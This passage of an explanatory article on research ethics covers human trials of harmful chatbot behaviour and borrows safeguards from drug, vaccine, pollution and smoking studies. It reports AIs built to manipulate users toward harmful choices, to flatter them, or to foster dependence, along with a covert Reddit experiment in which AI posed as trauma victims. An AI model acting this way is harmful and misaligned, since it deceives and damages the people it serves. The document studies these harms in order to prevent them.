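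The guide also raises the question of whose daily life the definition refers to. Ten minutes with a very warm chatbot adds almost nothing to the day of someone who already spends hours with one, but it is new to someone who has never tried one. If the standard is what most people do, it allows more exposure as chatbots spread, even if they turn out to be harmful. The University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* guidance partly avoids this problem by excluding from minimal risk any project that induces, or tries to induce, a long-term significant negative change in participants' behaviour or attitudes. On that reading, a trial that set out to make people lastingly dependent would exceed minimal risk no matter how many people were already dependent.

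The Common Rule covers research that the agencies conduct or fund. It doesn't cover a study that an AI company pays for itself unless the company agrees to follow the rule or works with an institution that does. Some universities go further than the law requires. Under the University of Washington's *minimal risk* policy, reviewers use the Common Rule's definition of minimal risk even when no federal regulation covers a study, and they consider psychological, social and economic risks as well as physical ones.

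Under the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association (WMA) revised in October 2024, researchers may proceed only if the importance of their objective outweighs the risks and burdens to participants. The Declaration isn't law and concerns medical research, but the WMA wants everyone involved in such research to follow it, not only doctors. Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024) lists two changes that matter for AI trials. The WMA now treats consent as an ongoing process, and it asks researchers to include under-represented groups responsibly, balancing their protection against the need to address health disparities.

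Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems on people outside the laboratory for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. Companies need a national authority's approval, must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. Article 61 requires companies to inform participants clearly about the test's nature, objectives, duration and possible inconvenience, and then get their consent. Both articles began to apply on 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed the main duties on high-risk systems.

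Few of the trials described so far would come under these articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and influencing votes but not companionship, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The articles are also poorly suited to trials of manipulation, because a conversation can't be reversed the way a refused loan can, and participants who are told that the trial is testing manipulation will know what to resist.

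### Whether consent can justify any risk

Adults may climb dangerous mountains, fight fires for a living or give a kidney to a stranger. It seems inconsistent to forbid them to take similar risks for science, especially if the results could protect millions of people. In *Limits to research risks*, Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe (2009) argue against fixing any limit on risk in advance for people who give informed consent. But they say researchers should still be cautious about a substantial chance of serious harm, because nobody can be sure that a particular study will benefit society.

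*Limits on risks for healthy volunteers in biomedical research* (Resnik, 2012) proposes exposing healthy volunteers to no more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death, permanent disability or severe illness. Resnik's main reason is that volunteers usually don't fully understand the risks they accept. He also argues that a disaster would damage the institutions involved and public trust in research.

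Resnik's reason is stronger in trials of dependence and manipulation. A frightened climber can turn back, but a participant who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may want to continue because of the dependence, and one who is being manipulated may not notice anything to object to. The right to withdraw protects people only while they can judge their own situation, and these trials can impair that ability. Someone outside the conversation therefore has to check on participants and be able to stop the exposure. In a related point, the Belmont commission wrote that researchers should periodically reassess any judgement that a person lacks autonomy.

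A 1% ceiling would also be too permissive for most AI trials. Kirk and colleagues gave a relationship-seeking AI to about 800 people. A 1% risk would mean about eight cases of serious harm among them, which is too many for a study of how warm a chatbot should be. Researchers also cannot know beforehand that the risk is below the ceiling. By the rule of three, they need about 300 participants without a single case to show that it is below 1%. They can limit the damage by starting with a small group and enlarging it only if nothing serious happens, but this check would miss a harm that takes months to appear.

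### What researchers do and what it costs

The UK AI Security Institute and an Oxford ethics committee approved the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which was open only to adults. Besides the button for reporting harm, participants received a weekly debriefing with educational material suited to their topics. At the end of the trial, the researchers explained the study's objectives to participants and gave them resources on relationships with AI.

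Even with these precautions, a trial may expose participants to behaviours that the researchers didn't intend to test. In automated tests of the same steering vector, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but participants assigned to a warmer AI probably also got a more sycophantic one. Before approving a trial that changes one behaviour, a committee needs to know which others will change with it.

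Other teams made the exposure milder. In Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low rather than cause real harm. They point out that the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and that their trials deliberately stay below that level.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested sycophancy on topics they regarded as harmless. In one of their two studies, 200 people discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and single-use plastics with one of four versions of an AI, and the interface blocked other topics. The versions didn't differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions. This is weak evidence about how sycophancy would affect someone who thinks their neighbours are spying on them. Ibrahim and colleagues took a greater risk in their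 three-week trial by choosing situations in which participants were considering something unwise, and learned more about the harm that people worry about.

Sabour and colleagues used imaginary choices and excluded people with health conditions. In the financial scenarios, participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option. Low self-esteem is common in depression, so the people they excluded may have been easier to manipulate than those who took part.

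Screening can remove a rare harm from the results almost completely. In the earlier example of a harm confined to the most susceptible 2% of users, a trial of 800 typical users had a 20% chance of recording no cases. If screening keeps out four-fifths of the susceptible people, that chance rises to 73%. The researchers would have protected their participants, but a finding of "no serious harm" would be very weak evidence about unscreened users.

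Sometimes a team removes a behaviour that it might have wanted to study. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day personalisation pilot with 119 people and found that the AI had sometimes heightened emotions. They changed its instructions in every arm and ran internal pilots to check that the change had worked. It would have been hard to justify leaving the problem in place for the main trial, in which almost a thousand people discussed their relationships. But a developer who used the same model with different instructions couldn't rely on that trial's results.

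Teams can recover some of this lost information. They can report how often a behaviour occurred before removing it, and run the original version on simulated users. They can also count every use of a harm button and every withdrawal due to distress as an outcome.

### Agreeing to be misled

The Belmont commission accepted that researchers may withhold information from participants if the study truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to debrief participants where appropriate. The revised Common Rule also lets researchers conducting brief, harmless experiments deceive adults who have agreed in advance to be misled about the study's nature or purpose.

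Asking people to agree in advance to being deceived respects them more than lying to them without asking, but it gives them little basis for judging the risk. Sabour and colleagues told participants that the study was about personalised AI-assisted decision-making, which was true but left out the fact most relevant to deciding whether to take part. A better consent form might state that the AI could give advice against the participant's interests, that the researchers won't reveal when, and that nobody should act on the advice before the debriefing.

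A general warning like this might leave much of the effect intact, but a detailed one probably wouldn't. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards a harmful conclusion. Someone who asked about managing their money, for example, might be nudged towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants began to see labels that identified the AI's tactics and hidden aims. People without labels moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 for those with labels. The general warnings about sycophancy tested by Ibrahim and colleagues had no clear effect on people's judgement. The two trials tested different behaviours, so the comparison only suggests that the detail matters.

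Debriefing participants doesn't always remove the effects of deceiving them. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after learning that the scores meant nothing, those given high scores rated their own ability higher than those given low scores rated theirs. A fuller debriefing, which also explained why false impressions persist, worked much better.

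The AI trials provide little evidence on whether debriefing reverses changes in belief. Smith and colleagues measured these changes before revealing the AI's aim, so their results can't show whether the reveal undid them. After explaining the deception, they asked again about trust in AI assistants, and on almost every question it was lower than before the study, with or without labels. This drop may be healthy caution or an unwanted side effect. Because every participant had talked to the manipulative AI, it is also unclear whether the conversation or the explanation caused it. Researchers could randomly assign participants to a standard or a fuller debriefing, then measure the target belief that day and a month later.

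### Attachment, minors and private information

Ending a trial of attachment can itself cause distress. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. Letting participants keep an AI that researchers suspect causes dependence isn't a good remedy. The researchers could instead announce the end date at the start, space out the last conversations and contact people afterwards, particularly those who reported the most sadness. A gradual ending would also change what the trial measures, so every arm would need to end the same way.

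Kirk and colleagues admitted only adults to their trials, although they cite reports that as many as 70% of US teenagers have used AI companions. The Belmont Report left unresolved whether research may expose children to more than minimal risk when it doesn't directly benefit them. Some people considered such research unacceptable, while others replied that banning it would block research of great benefit to children in future. In the US, some paediatric studies above minimal risk need the approval of a national panel. Researchers could avoid much of the difficulty by recruiting teenagers who already use a companion and, with their parents' permission, randomly assigning some to a less warm version or a daily limit. Each participant would then have a chance of benefiting, and nobody would use the AI more because of the trial.

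People also tell chatbots things they would not write on a questionnaire. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, comfort with disclosing personal matters was high in every arm and slightly higher with the warmer AI. Participants consent before feeling this effect, so they may not foresee how much they will reveal. In their personalisation trial, Akbulut and colleagues presented a questionnaire covering life events, lifestyle details and psychological tests as an eligibility check. Participants could skip any question and, after the debriefing, ask the team to delete their answers and conversations. The right to deletion matters most to those who learn only at the debriefing how the team used their information.

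### Ethics boards inside companies

Google DeepMind's ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the manipulation studies. An internal board also approved the personalisation trial. Internal boards understand the technology and can act quickly, and without them some company research would have no ethical review. But the company pays for the review, owns the product and may lose money if a trial finds harm.

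An internal board could approve too little risk, though critics tend to worry that it will approve too much. Allowing only mild doses and healthy volunteers protects participants but also makes an embarrassing result less likely, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive mattered more. The Common Rule requires a review board to have at least one member with no tie to the institution, and it bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A company could adopt the same rules voluntarily, publish its board's decisions and let an outside body decide when to stop a trial.

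A university committee isn't a guarantee either, as an experiment on the discussion site Reddit showed.

### Experiments without consent

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, another AI guessed a user's age, gender and politics from their past posts to help tailor the comment to them. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters.

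The researchers argued that people on the forum had asked for challenges to their views, that a human had checked every comment, and that only an unannounced test could show how persuasive AI is in real life. They also argued that malicious groups could already do the same without telling anyone. The moderators replied that nobody had agreed to argue with a machine posing as a trauma victim, and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. They added that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to tell participants as much as possible and follow the site's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

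The case for secrecy is also weaker than it looks, because researchers can run large trials with consent. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost 77,000 consenting people for their 2025 trials. A covert field experiment is more realistic, but it has no baseline questionnaire and no way to find out who became distressed. It is particularly poor at detecting long-term harm, since researchers can't readily follow up people who don't know they took part.

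Facebook had run into similar objections a decade earlier. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that the company hid some emotional posts from 689,003 users' news feeds for a week in 2012. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern that the company might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. The Common Rule didn't apply to Facebook because it was a private company.

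Defenders pointed out that the effect was tiny and that Facebook's software already chose which posts people saw. Critics answered that the company couldn't have known the effect would be tiny for everyone, and that it hadn't tried to exclude depressed users. The public learned about the experiment because the researchers published it. If companies responded by no longer publishing such experiments, users would know less about them without being any safer.

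### Trials compared with ordinary releases

Companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users without asking each time. These tests usually measure whether people like a version or keep using it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after small tests of this kind suggested that users liked it, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. Everyone using ChatGPT that week was exposed to more sycophancy without a consent form, a baseline measurement or a debriefing.

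*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found across 16 studies that many participants accepted either of two policies for everyone but disapproved of a randomised comparison between them. People may likewise object more to a trial that gives a model to a thousand volunteers than to a general release of the same model, odd as that seems. One possible reason is that an experiment makes it obvious that nobody knows which option is better, while a release looks like a confident decision.

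But the comparison with a release doesn't justify every trial. Ordinary users choose a product because they expect to benefit and can stop when they like, whereas researchers decide which version participants get and pay them to keep using it. Some trials also test an AI that is worse than anything on the market. Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic version ended with the right answer only 8.7% of the time when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one, compared with 59.6% for the same model without special instructions. Although giving people the unmodified model exposes them to little that they wouldn't meet anyway, giving them the modified one needs its own justification, such as finding out where harm begins.

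When a company is about to release a model, a trial can harm far fewer people than releasing it untested. In the earlier example of a harm that rises from 2 to 4 per 1,000, a trial large enough to detect the rise would harm about 23 extra people, whereas an untested release to 10 million users would harm 20,000. But if the company would release the model whatever the trial found, the 23 people would be harmed for nothing, so a committee should ask before the trial begins what result would stop the release.

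## How other fields test harmful exposures on people

Drug companies, vaccine researchers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have exposed volunteers to suspected harms for decades, and regulators wrote some of the rules for these trials after people got hurt. In all these fields, researchers measure effects that appear quickly and are reversible, rather than waiting for volunteers to develop an addiction or a chronic disease. They rely on other evidence to assess those slower harms.

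### Rating how much people like a drug

A drug that acts on the brain can be safe at the prescribed dose and still attract people who take it for pleasure. Before approving such a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may want a human abuse potential study. The FDA's guidance for companies, *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017), describes these studies. They are the nearest existing model for a trial of dependence on AI, because researchers try to find out whether people will misuse a pleasant product while keeping participants from becoming dependent on it.

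The participants are experienced recreational users of similar drugs, who can recognise and tolerate the effects. The FDA advises against recruiting people who have never used such drugs, because nobody has shown that their answers predict abuse. Researchers exclude anyone who is dependent on a drug other than caffeine or nicotine, is in treatment or recovery, or has a serious psychiatric condition. In opioid studies, they check for dependence by giving volunteers naloxone, which blocks opioids, and watching for withdrawal symptoms.

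Each volunteer first tries a placebo and a positive control, which is a drug that people are known to abuse. They rate both from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither liking nor disliking. To continue, they must rate the placebo between 40 and 60 and the positive control outside that range, with at least 15 points between the two.

In the main phase, everyone takes every treatment once, in random order: a placebo, one or two doses of the known drug and at least three doses of the new one. The doses usually go up to two or three times the highest dose that doctors would prescribe, if that is safe. Between sessions, researchers typically wait five half-lives of the drug that clears most slowly, which leaves about 3% of it in the body. The main outcome is how much people like the drug at its peak. Researchers also ask people later whether they would take it again.

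Most trials start from the assumption that a treatment has no effect and look for evidence against it. Here the starting assumption is that people will abuse the new drug. If C, T and P are the average ratings of the known drug, the new drug and the placebo, the company tries to show that

C − P > δ₁

C − T > δ₂

T − P < δ₃

where the δs are margins it has justified in advance. The first line checks that the study works. If participants don't clearly prefer a known drug of abuse to a placebo, their indifference to the new drug means nothing. The other two lines say that people like the new drug less than the known one, and about as little as the placebo.

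The burden of proof matters a lot for small trials. The Replika trial had about 90 people in each group. Even if it had found no difference in social health, the one-sided 95% upper limit on harm would have been 1.645 × √(2/90), or 0.25 standard deviations, so by the FDA's logic it would have failed to rule out a harm of 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a harm that large when the true effect is zero, a trial needs 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.2², or about 310 people per group.

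### A comparison chatbot with a known harm

To copy this design, AI researchers would need their own positive control, a chatbot that reliably makes people dependent. One candidate is the moderately warm chatbot that produced the most attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Another is a reconstruction of the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Neither is equivalent to the drugs used in abuse studies. The FDA recommends that the positive control be a drug it has already approved and that the law restricts because of its potential for abuse, so there is a record of its effects outside the laboratory. No chatbot has a comparable record. Researchers would first have to show in repeated trials that a candidate chatbot raises some measure of dependence, and then that people who score high on this measure later struggle to control their use. Until they have done both,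 they can use the comparison chatbot only to show that a trial can detect attachment. Someone would also have to keep the same version of the chatbot running for years.

The comparison chatbot only needs to be harmful enough for the trial to detect the harm. Researchers could recruit people who already use companion apps, exclude those who have tried and failed to stop, and use an impersonal assistant as the placebo. The trial would add little to participants' usual exposure, but its results might not apply to people who have never used a companion app. Participants would also soon notice which chatbot was the impersonal one.

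Ratings of liking could mislead in AI trials, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial people's liking for the warm AI fell while their wanting rose. Drug companies usually study physical dependence separately. At the end of a trial of whether a drug works, they stop the drug abruptly and use questionnaires, diaries and physical measurements to monitor patients for withdrawal for at least five half-lives. AI researchers could likewise cut off access after a month and record sleep, mood and attempts to find a substitute.

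Withdrawal symptoms don't show that people will abuse a drug either. The FDA points out that stopping beta-blockers, a common heart medicine, can cause withdrawal symptoms although people don't abuse these drugs. US officials therefore weigh eight factors, including how people actually use a drug and its risk to public health, when deciding how tightly to control it. A drug that scores high in the laboratory may cause little harm if it is hard to get. A chatbot that users find only mildly likeable could cause more harm than expected from its score if it is free and sends them messages all day.

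### Raising the dose in steps

On 13 March 2006, researchers at a private unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London first gave people TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. All six men given the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction within about 90 minutes and were critically ill within 16 hours, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

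The earliest severe headache began 50 minutes after an infusion. By then, most of the men had already received their infusions. Waiting a few hours after the first dose of the drug would probably have spared the other five men who received it. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the UK regulator's medical assessor hadn't questioned the interval between the men's doses. The ethics committee had asked how the researchers calculated the men's payment, but not why they planned to dose eight people within two hours. The society recommended that researchers justify both the time between dosing one person and the next and the size of each dose increase.

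A government panel made 22 recommendations on drug testing (BMJ, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). They included dosing people one after another and calculating the first dose from a broader range of evidence (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*).

Many of these precautions now appear in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers the earliest trials of a drug in people. Researchers use data from animals and human cells to estimate the dose that will have the drug's intended effect, and they normally start healthy volunteers below that dose by a safety margin. They set the largest permitted dose increase and the maximum exposure in advance. In each group, one person gets the drug first, and researchers review that person's results before dosing anyone else.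 They review the whole group's results before raising the dose. Dosing stops if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe but less dangerous ones.

The agency revised its guideline after a trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg of the drug BIA 10-2474 without serious problems. Other volunteers then took 50 mg a day, and after several days one died and others were hospitalized. The single-dose results had not shown that smaller repeated doses would be safe. Similarly, one conversation with a chatbot may not show the effects of daily use.

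AI researchers could raise a model's warmth or flattery in the same way, after trying each level on simulated users, but they would need longer gaps. TGN1412's effects appeared in about an hour. If a harm takes three months to appear, testing five levels one after another takes at least 15 months, and a new model may replace the one under test before the trial ends.

The stopping rule would also need to change. Suppose 1 adult in 500 has a mental health crisis in a given month, whether or not they use AI. A trial of 800 people then has an 80% chance (1 − e⁻¹·⁶) of at least one crisis in its first month, so stopping at the first crisis would end most trials of harmless chatbots. Researchers could instead immediately suspend exposure for anyone who has a crisis, and stop the whole trial once crises are clearly more common in one arm.

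### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In an infection challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley, Mann and Kalinova, 2022) describes the first such trial for COVID-19. The researchers put drops containing the original strain of the virus into the noses of 36 people aged 18 to 29 with no evidence of earlier infection or vaccination.

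Two of the 36 participants turned out to have developed antibodies before the trial began, so the main analysis left them out. Killingley and colleagues found that 18 of the other 34 (53%) became infected, and that the amount of virus in their bodies peaked after about five days. Williams's *First COVID-19 Human Challenge Trial Reveals Uneven Susceptibility* notes that the researchers reported no safety problems.

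The trial's researchers scanned volunteers' hearts and chests, tested their blood and excluded people with known risk factors for severe disease. To limit the risk, they chose the lowest dose they could measure by growing the virus in cells, according to *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics*. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* describes how a specialist national ethics committee approved the plan and volunteers stayed in single rooms with air pressure low enough to keep the virus in. They remained there for at least 14 days and until their nose and throat swabs were clear on two consecutive days. The researchers assigned six of them to early treatment with the antiviral remdesivir.

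The World Health Organization drew up eight criteria for COVID-19 challenge trials. They cover consent, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, public consultation, and the choice of participants and sites. *Ethics review of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, by Kolstoe, Littler and colleagues, reports on a workshop that assessed how useful these criteria had been.

The trial was far too small to show that infecting young adults was safe. Even if none of 18 infected people becomes seriously ill, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 15%, since 0.85¹⁸ is about 0.05. The researchers were confident because they had a year of pandemic data on how the disease affected young, healthy people. AI researchers have no similar data on the risks, by age and health, of using a flattering chatbot for a month. They would need better surveys and records before they could justify exposures as strong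 as those in challenge trials.

Researchers followed the volunteers for about a year, with visits at roughly 30, 90, 180, 270 and 360 days. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that the infected volunteers scored lower on tests of memory and reasoning than the uninfected ones, although none reported lasting problems with their thinking. Researchers had given everyone the virus, so infection wasn't randomly assigned, and some earlier difference between the groups may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that AI trials should test judgement and attention directly as well as ask people how they feel.

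### Breathing polluted air

The EPA asks volunteers at its laboratory in North Carolina to sit or exercise in a sealed chamber while they breathe ozone, diesel exhaust or particles from city air. Most are healthy adults, though some studies include people with mild asthma or other risk factors. An exposure typically lasts a few hours, at concentrations similar to those in polluted cities. Researchers measure breathing, heart rhythm and inflammation, and stop the exposure if they see a warning sign. In one study, a 58-year-old woman developed an irregular heartbeat after 23 minutes of breathing concentrated particles. The researchers stopped the exposure, and her heartbeat returned to normal about two hours later.

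These studies can show the exposure level at which an effect begins. In 2015, the EPA lowered its limit for ozone to 70 parts per billion, partly because chamber studies had found symptoms and reduced lung function in exercising adults exposed to 72. The effects usually pass within a day or so.

A few hours in a chamber can't show whether years of pollution cause heart disease. A volunteer who breathes 200 micrograms of particles per cubic metre for two hours gets less than half a per cent of the exposure of someone who breathes 10 micrograms all year (400 microgram-hours per cubic metre, compared with 87,600). Such a small dose is fairly safe but useless for detecting chronic disease, so researchers use cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years. In the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years, death rates were 26% higher in the most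 polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjustment for smoking and other risks. Chamber studies support the view that pollution contributed to the extra deaths by showing that it affects the heart and lungs within hours.

Critics accused the EPA of telling the public that particles kill while telling volunteers that the exposures were safe. Both statements could be roughly true, because a risk that is tiny for one person over two hours can cause many deaths among millions of people over years. But the agency's inspector general found in 2014 that the EPA's consent forms described the risks inconsistently. Only two of the five he examined mentioned the risk of death for older people with heart disease.

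The National Academies reviewed eight of the EPA's studies in *Controlled Human Inhalation-Exposure Studies at EPA* (2017). They concluded that the benefits to society outweighed the risks to participants. They recommended that the EPA continue such studies, provided that each study informs policy in a way no other method can and that researchers have good reason to expect only brief, reversible effects. Applied to AI, the second condition would allow a trial that causes a few days of sadness at parting, but not one designed to end a friendship.

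Pesticide companies tested people to argue for higher exposure limits. Regulators usually divide the highest dose that seems harmless to animals by 10, because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others. A company that showed a dose to be harmless in people could argue for dropping the first factor and selling a product that left ten times as much residue. Some of these studies had very few volunteers at each dose. If none of eight people reacts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is still 31%.

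In 2006, the EPA adopted a rule that bans intentional exposure studies on children and pregnant women, and set up an outside Human Studies Review Board. The board examines new pesticide studies before they begin and again before the EPA relies on their results. The EPA won't use data from unethical studies unless the data are crucial to setting a stricter limit that protects public health. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to let a company defend a product with data from a secret experiment on its users, but still use the data to restrict the product.

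### How researchers established the harms of smoking

Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke for 30 years, so researchers began with people who already had lung cancer. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 men in hospital with other illnesses. Two of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. From 1951, they followed more than 34,000 male British doctors. After 50 years, the study showed that men born in the first decades of the 20th century who kept smoking had died about ten years earlier than those who never smoked. Stopping at 60 gained them about three years, and stopping at 30 gained almost all ten.

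Some sceptics, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, suggested that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how common such a trait would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait. If the risk of cancer is r with the trait and s without it, smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' is

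[p₁r + (1 − p₁)s] / [p₀r + (1 − p₀)s]

This ratio is largest when s is zero, and then it equals p₁/p₀. Smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among them as among nonsmokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

The same argument rules out far fewer alternative explanations for the evidence on AI. In Perlis and colleagues' survey, at least moderate symptoms of depression were only 1.24 times as common among daily AI users as among everyone else. A trait 24% more common among daily users could explain that difference if nobody without the trait had such symptoms. A trait with a weaker effect would have to differ somewhat more between the two groups. Cohort studies could settle whether smoking was harmful largely because its effect was enormous, so a cohort study of chatbot users will be much less convincing if it finds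 a small difference.

Trials that helped people stop smoking added randomised evidence. The Lung Health Study recruited 5,887 smokers with early lung disease and offered a random two-thirds an intensive programme to help them quit. Five years later, 21.7% of this group had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 5.4% of the controls. After about 14 years, the group offered the programme had a death rate of 8.8 per 1,000 people a year, 15% lower than the controls' 10.4. The researchers compared everyone offered the programme with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they quit. An AI trial could similarly offer some heavy users help to cut down and follow both groups for years, far longer than the deactivation experiments did.

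### Monitoring drugs after release

Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people at most, so some harms emerge only after its release. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to regulators, who look for patterns. To track drug abuse, the FDA also draws on national surveys, poison centres, treatment programmes, medical examiners, police reports and internet forums. It asks companies to present these figures alongside prescription numbers and, where possible, data on similar drugs. It says these figures don't replace a thorough assessment before approval.

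Because many cases go unreported, analysts often compare proportions of reports instead of rates. Suppose 30 of 1,000 complaints about one chatbot (3%) mention delusions, compared with 50 of 10,000 complaints about other chatbots (0.5%). This sixfold difference is a good reason to investigate, but a widely read news story about the first chatbot could also produce it.

Reports work best for harms that are rare and distinctive. A doctor who sees an unusual birth defect will look for a cause, but a heart attack in a 65-year-old seems ordinary. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, had been on the market for five years when a trial testing whether it prevented bowel growths showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Of 1,287 people taking it, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 taking a placebo. That is about one extra case for every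 64 people treated over roughly three years. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004. Loneliness and divorce also seem ordinary, so complaints alone are unlikely to reveal whether a chatbot makes them more common.

### The fields side by side

| Field | Participants | Dose | End of exposure | Measured directly | Left to other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse potential | Experienced users who aren't dependent | Placebo, a known drug and three or more doses of the new one | After one session with each | Liking and wish to take it again | Misuse and addiction |
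| First-in-human drug trials | Healthy volunteers or patients | Low at first, then rising in steps | At a preset maximum or after serious reactions | Side effects and drug levels | Rare and delayed harms |
| COVID-19 challenge | Screened adults aged 18 to 29 | Lowest measurable amount of virus | Isolation until swabs are clear | Infection, symptoms and memory | Severe illness and risks to older people |
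| Polluted air | Mostly healthy adults | Near the levels in polluted cities | After hours or at a warning sign | Breathing, heart rhythm and inflammation | Chronic disease and death |
| Smoking | People who already smoked | Their own choice | When they quit, some with randomly assigned help | Disease and death | Biological mechanisms |
| AI trials | Consenting adults, sometimes screened | A randomly assigned version of an AI | After one conversation to four weeks | Beliefs, attachment and loneliness | Lasting dependence and rare crises |

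### What AI researchers can borrow

Graded doses are the easiest feature to copy, and Kirk and colleagues have already used them to study warmth. Drug researchers also test doses above the recommended one, because they expect some people to take too much. No chatbot trial has randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for as many hours a day as the heaviest users do. A cautious trial would start with people who already talk to a chatbot for an hour a day, assign some of them to use it less, and not increase anyone's use until those results are in.

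A positive control would make findings of no effect far more informative. Even before anyone has validated a harmful chatbot, researchers could include a version known to raise attachment and check that their questionnaire detects the increase. If it doesn't, they can't conclude much about the other versions.

Independent monitoring would help make an AI trial safer and more credible. The European Medicines Agency advises companies to consider including outside experts in the group that decides whether a trial may continue. In an AI trial, such a group could see which arm each person was in and check whether crises were more common in one arm, while the researchers who talk to participants could not see the assignments. The EPA's review board also works in public, which a company's internal board rarely does.

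AI trials could also copy the long follow-up in the COVID-19 study, which isolated volunteers for about two weeks and observed them for a year. The company or researchers can be required to carry out follow-up, but volunteers must remain free to leave. In the US, the FDA can require a drug company to run further studies after approval. A regulator could similarly require AI companies to fund follow-up at fixed dates and publish how many people took part, so that a company couldn't drop the study once its product was selling well.

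### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A 10 mg pill contains the same dose for everyone, but a chatbot set to a given warmth responds to what each person tells it. Someone who writes about a bereavement will get warmer replies than someone who asks about a parking fine. Drug researchers face a milder version of this problem because bodies absorb drugs differently, so they take blood samples to measure how much of the drug reached each person. AI researchers can similarly score the transcripts for warmth. But people who grow attached to a chatbot may confide in it more and get warmer replies, so the measured dose is partly an effect of the attachment. Researchers avoid this bias by comparing people by the setting they were assigned, and can use the transcripts to check how much the arms differed in practice.

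Effects that carry over from one condition to the next are a bigger obstacle. Participants in abuse potential studies try every treatment, so researchers can compare each person with themselves. If participants' scores under two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, such a trial needs only a quarter as many people as one with separate groups: about 200 instead of 786 to detect an effect size (d) of 0.2. But the comparison is only valid if the effects of each treatment have worn off before the next begins.

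The effects of a conversation have no known half-life. If the changes of opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials faded at a steady rate, the results of the one-month follow-up would imply a half-life of about 23 days, and five half-lives would take nearly four months. But at that rate, only 1% of the change would remain after five months, far less than the team found in its later study. Some effects may never wear off, because a person who has used a warm chatbot for a month will judge a cold one differently from someone who has never used the warm one. Trials of dependence therefore need separate groups and many more people.

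Drug regulators can also keep a product off the market until its maker has tested it, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. AI researchers will therefore often have to study existing users, as earlier researchers studied smokers. A study of smokers that began in 1951 remained relevant for decades because cigarettes changed slowly, but a chatbot may change several times in a year. A cohort study of AI users will be hard to interpret unless companies keep old versions available for testing and, with users' permission, record which version each person used and for how long.
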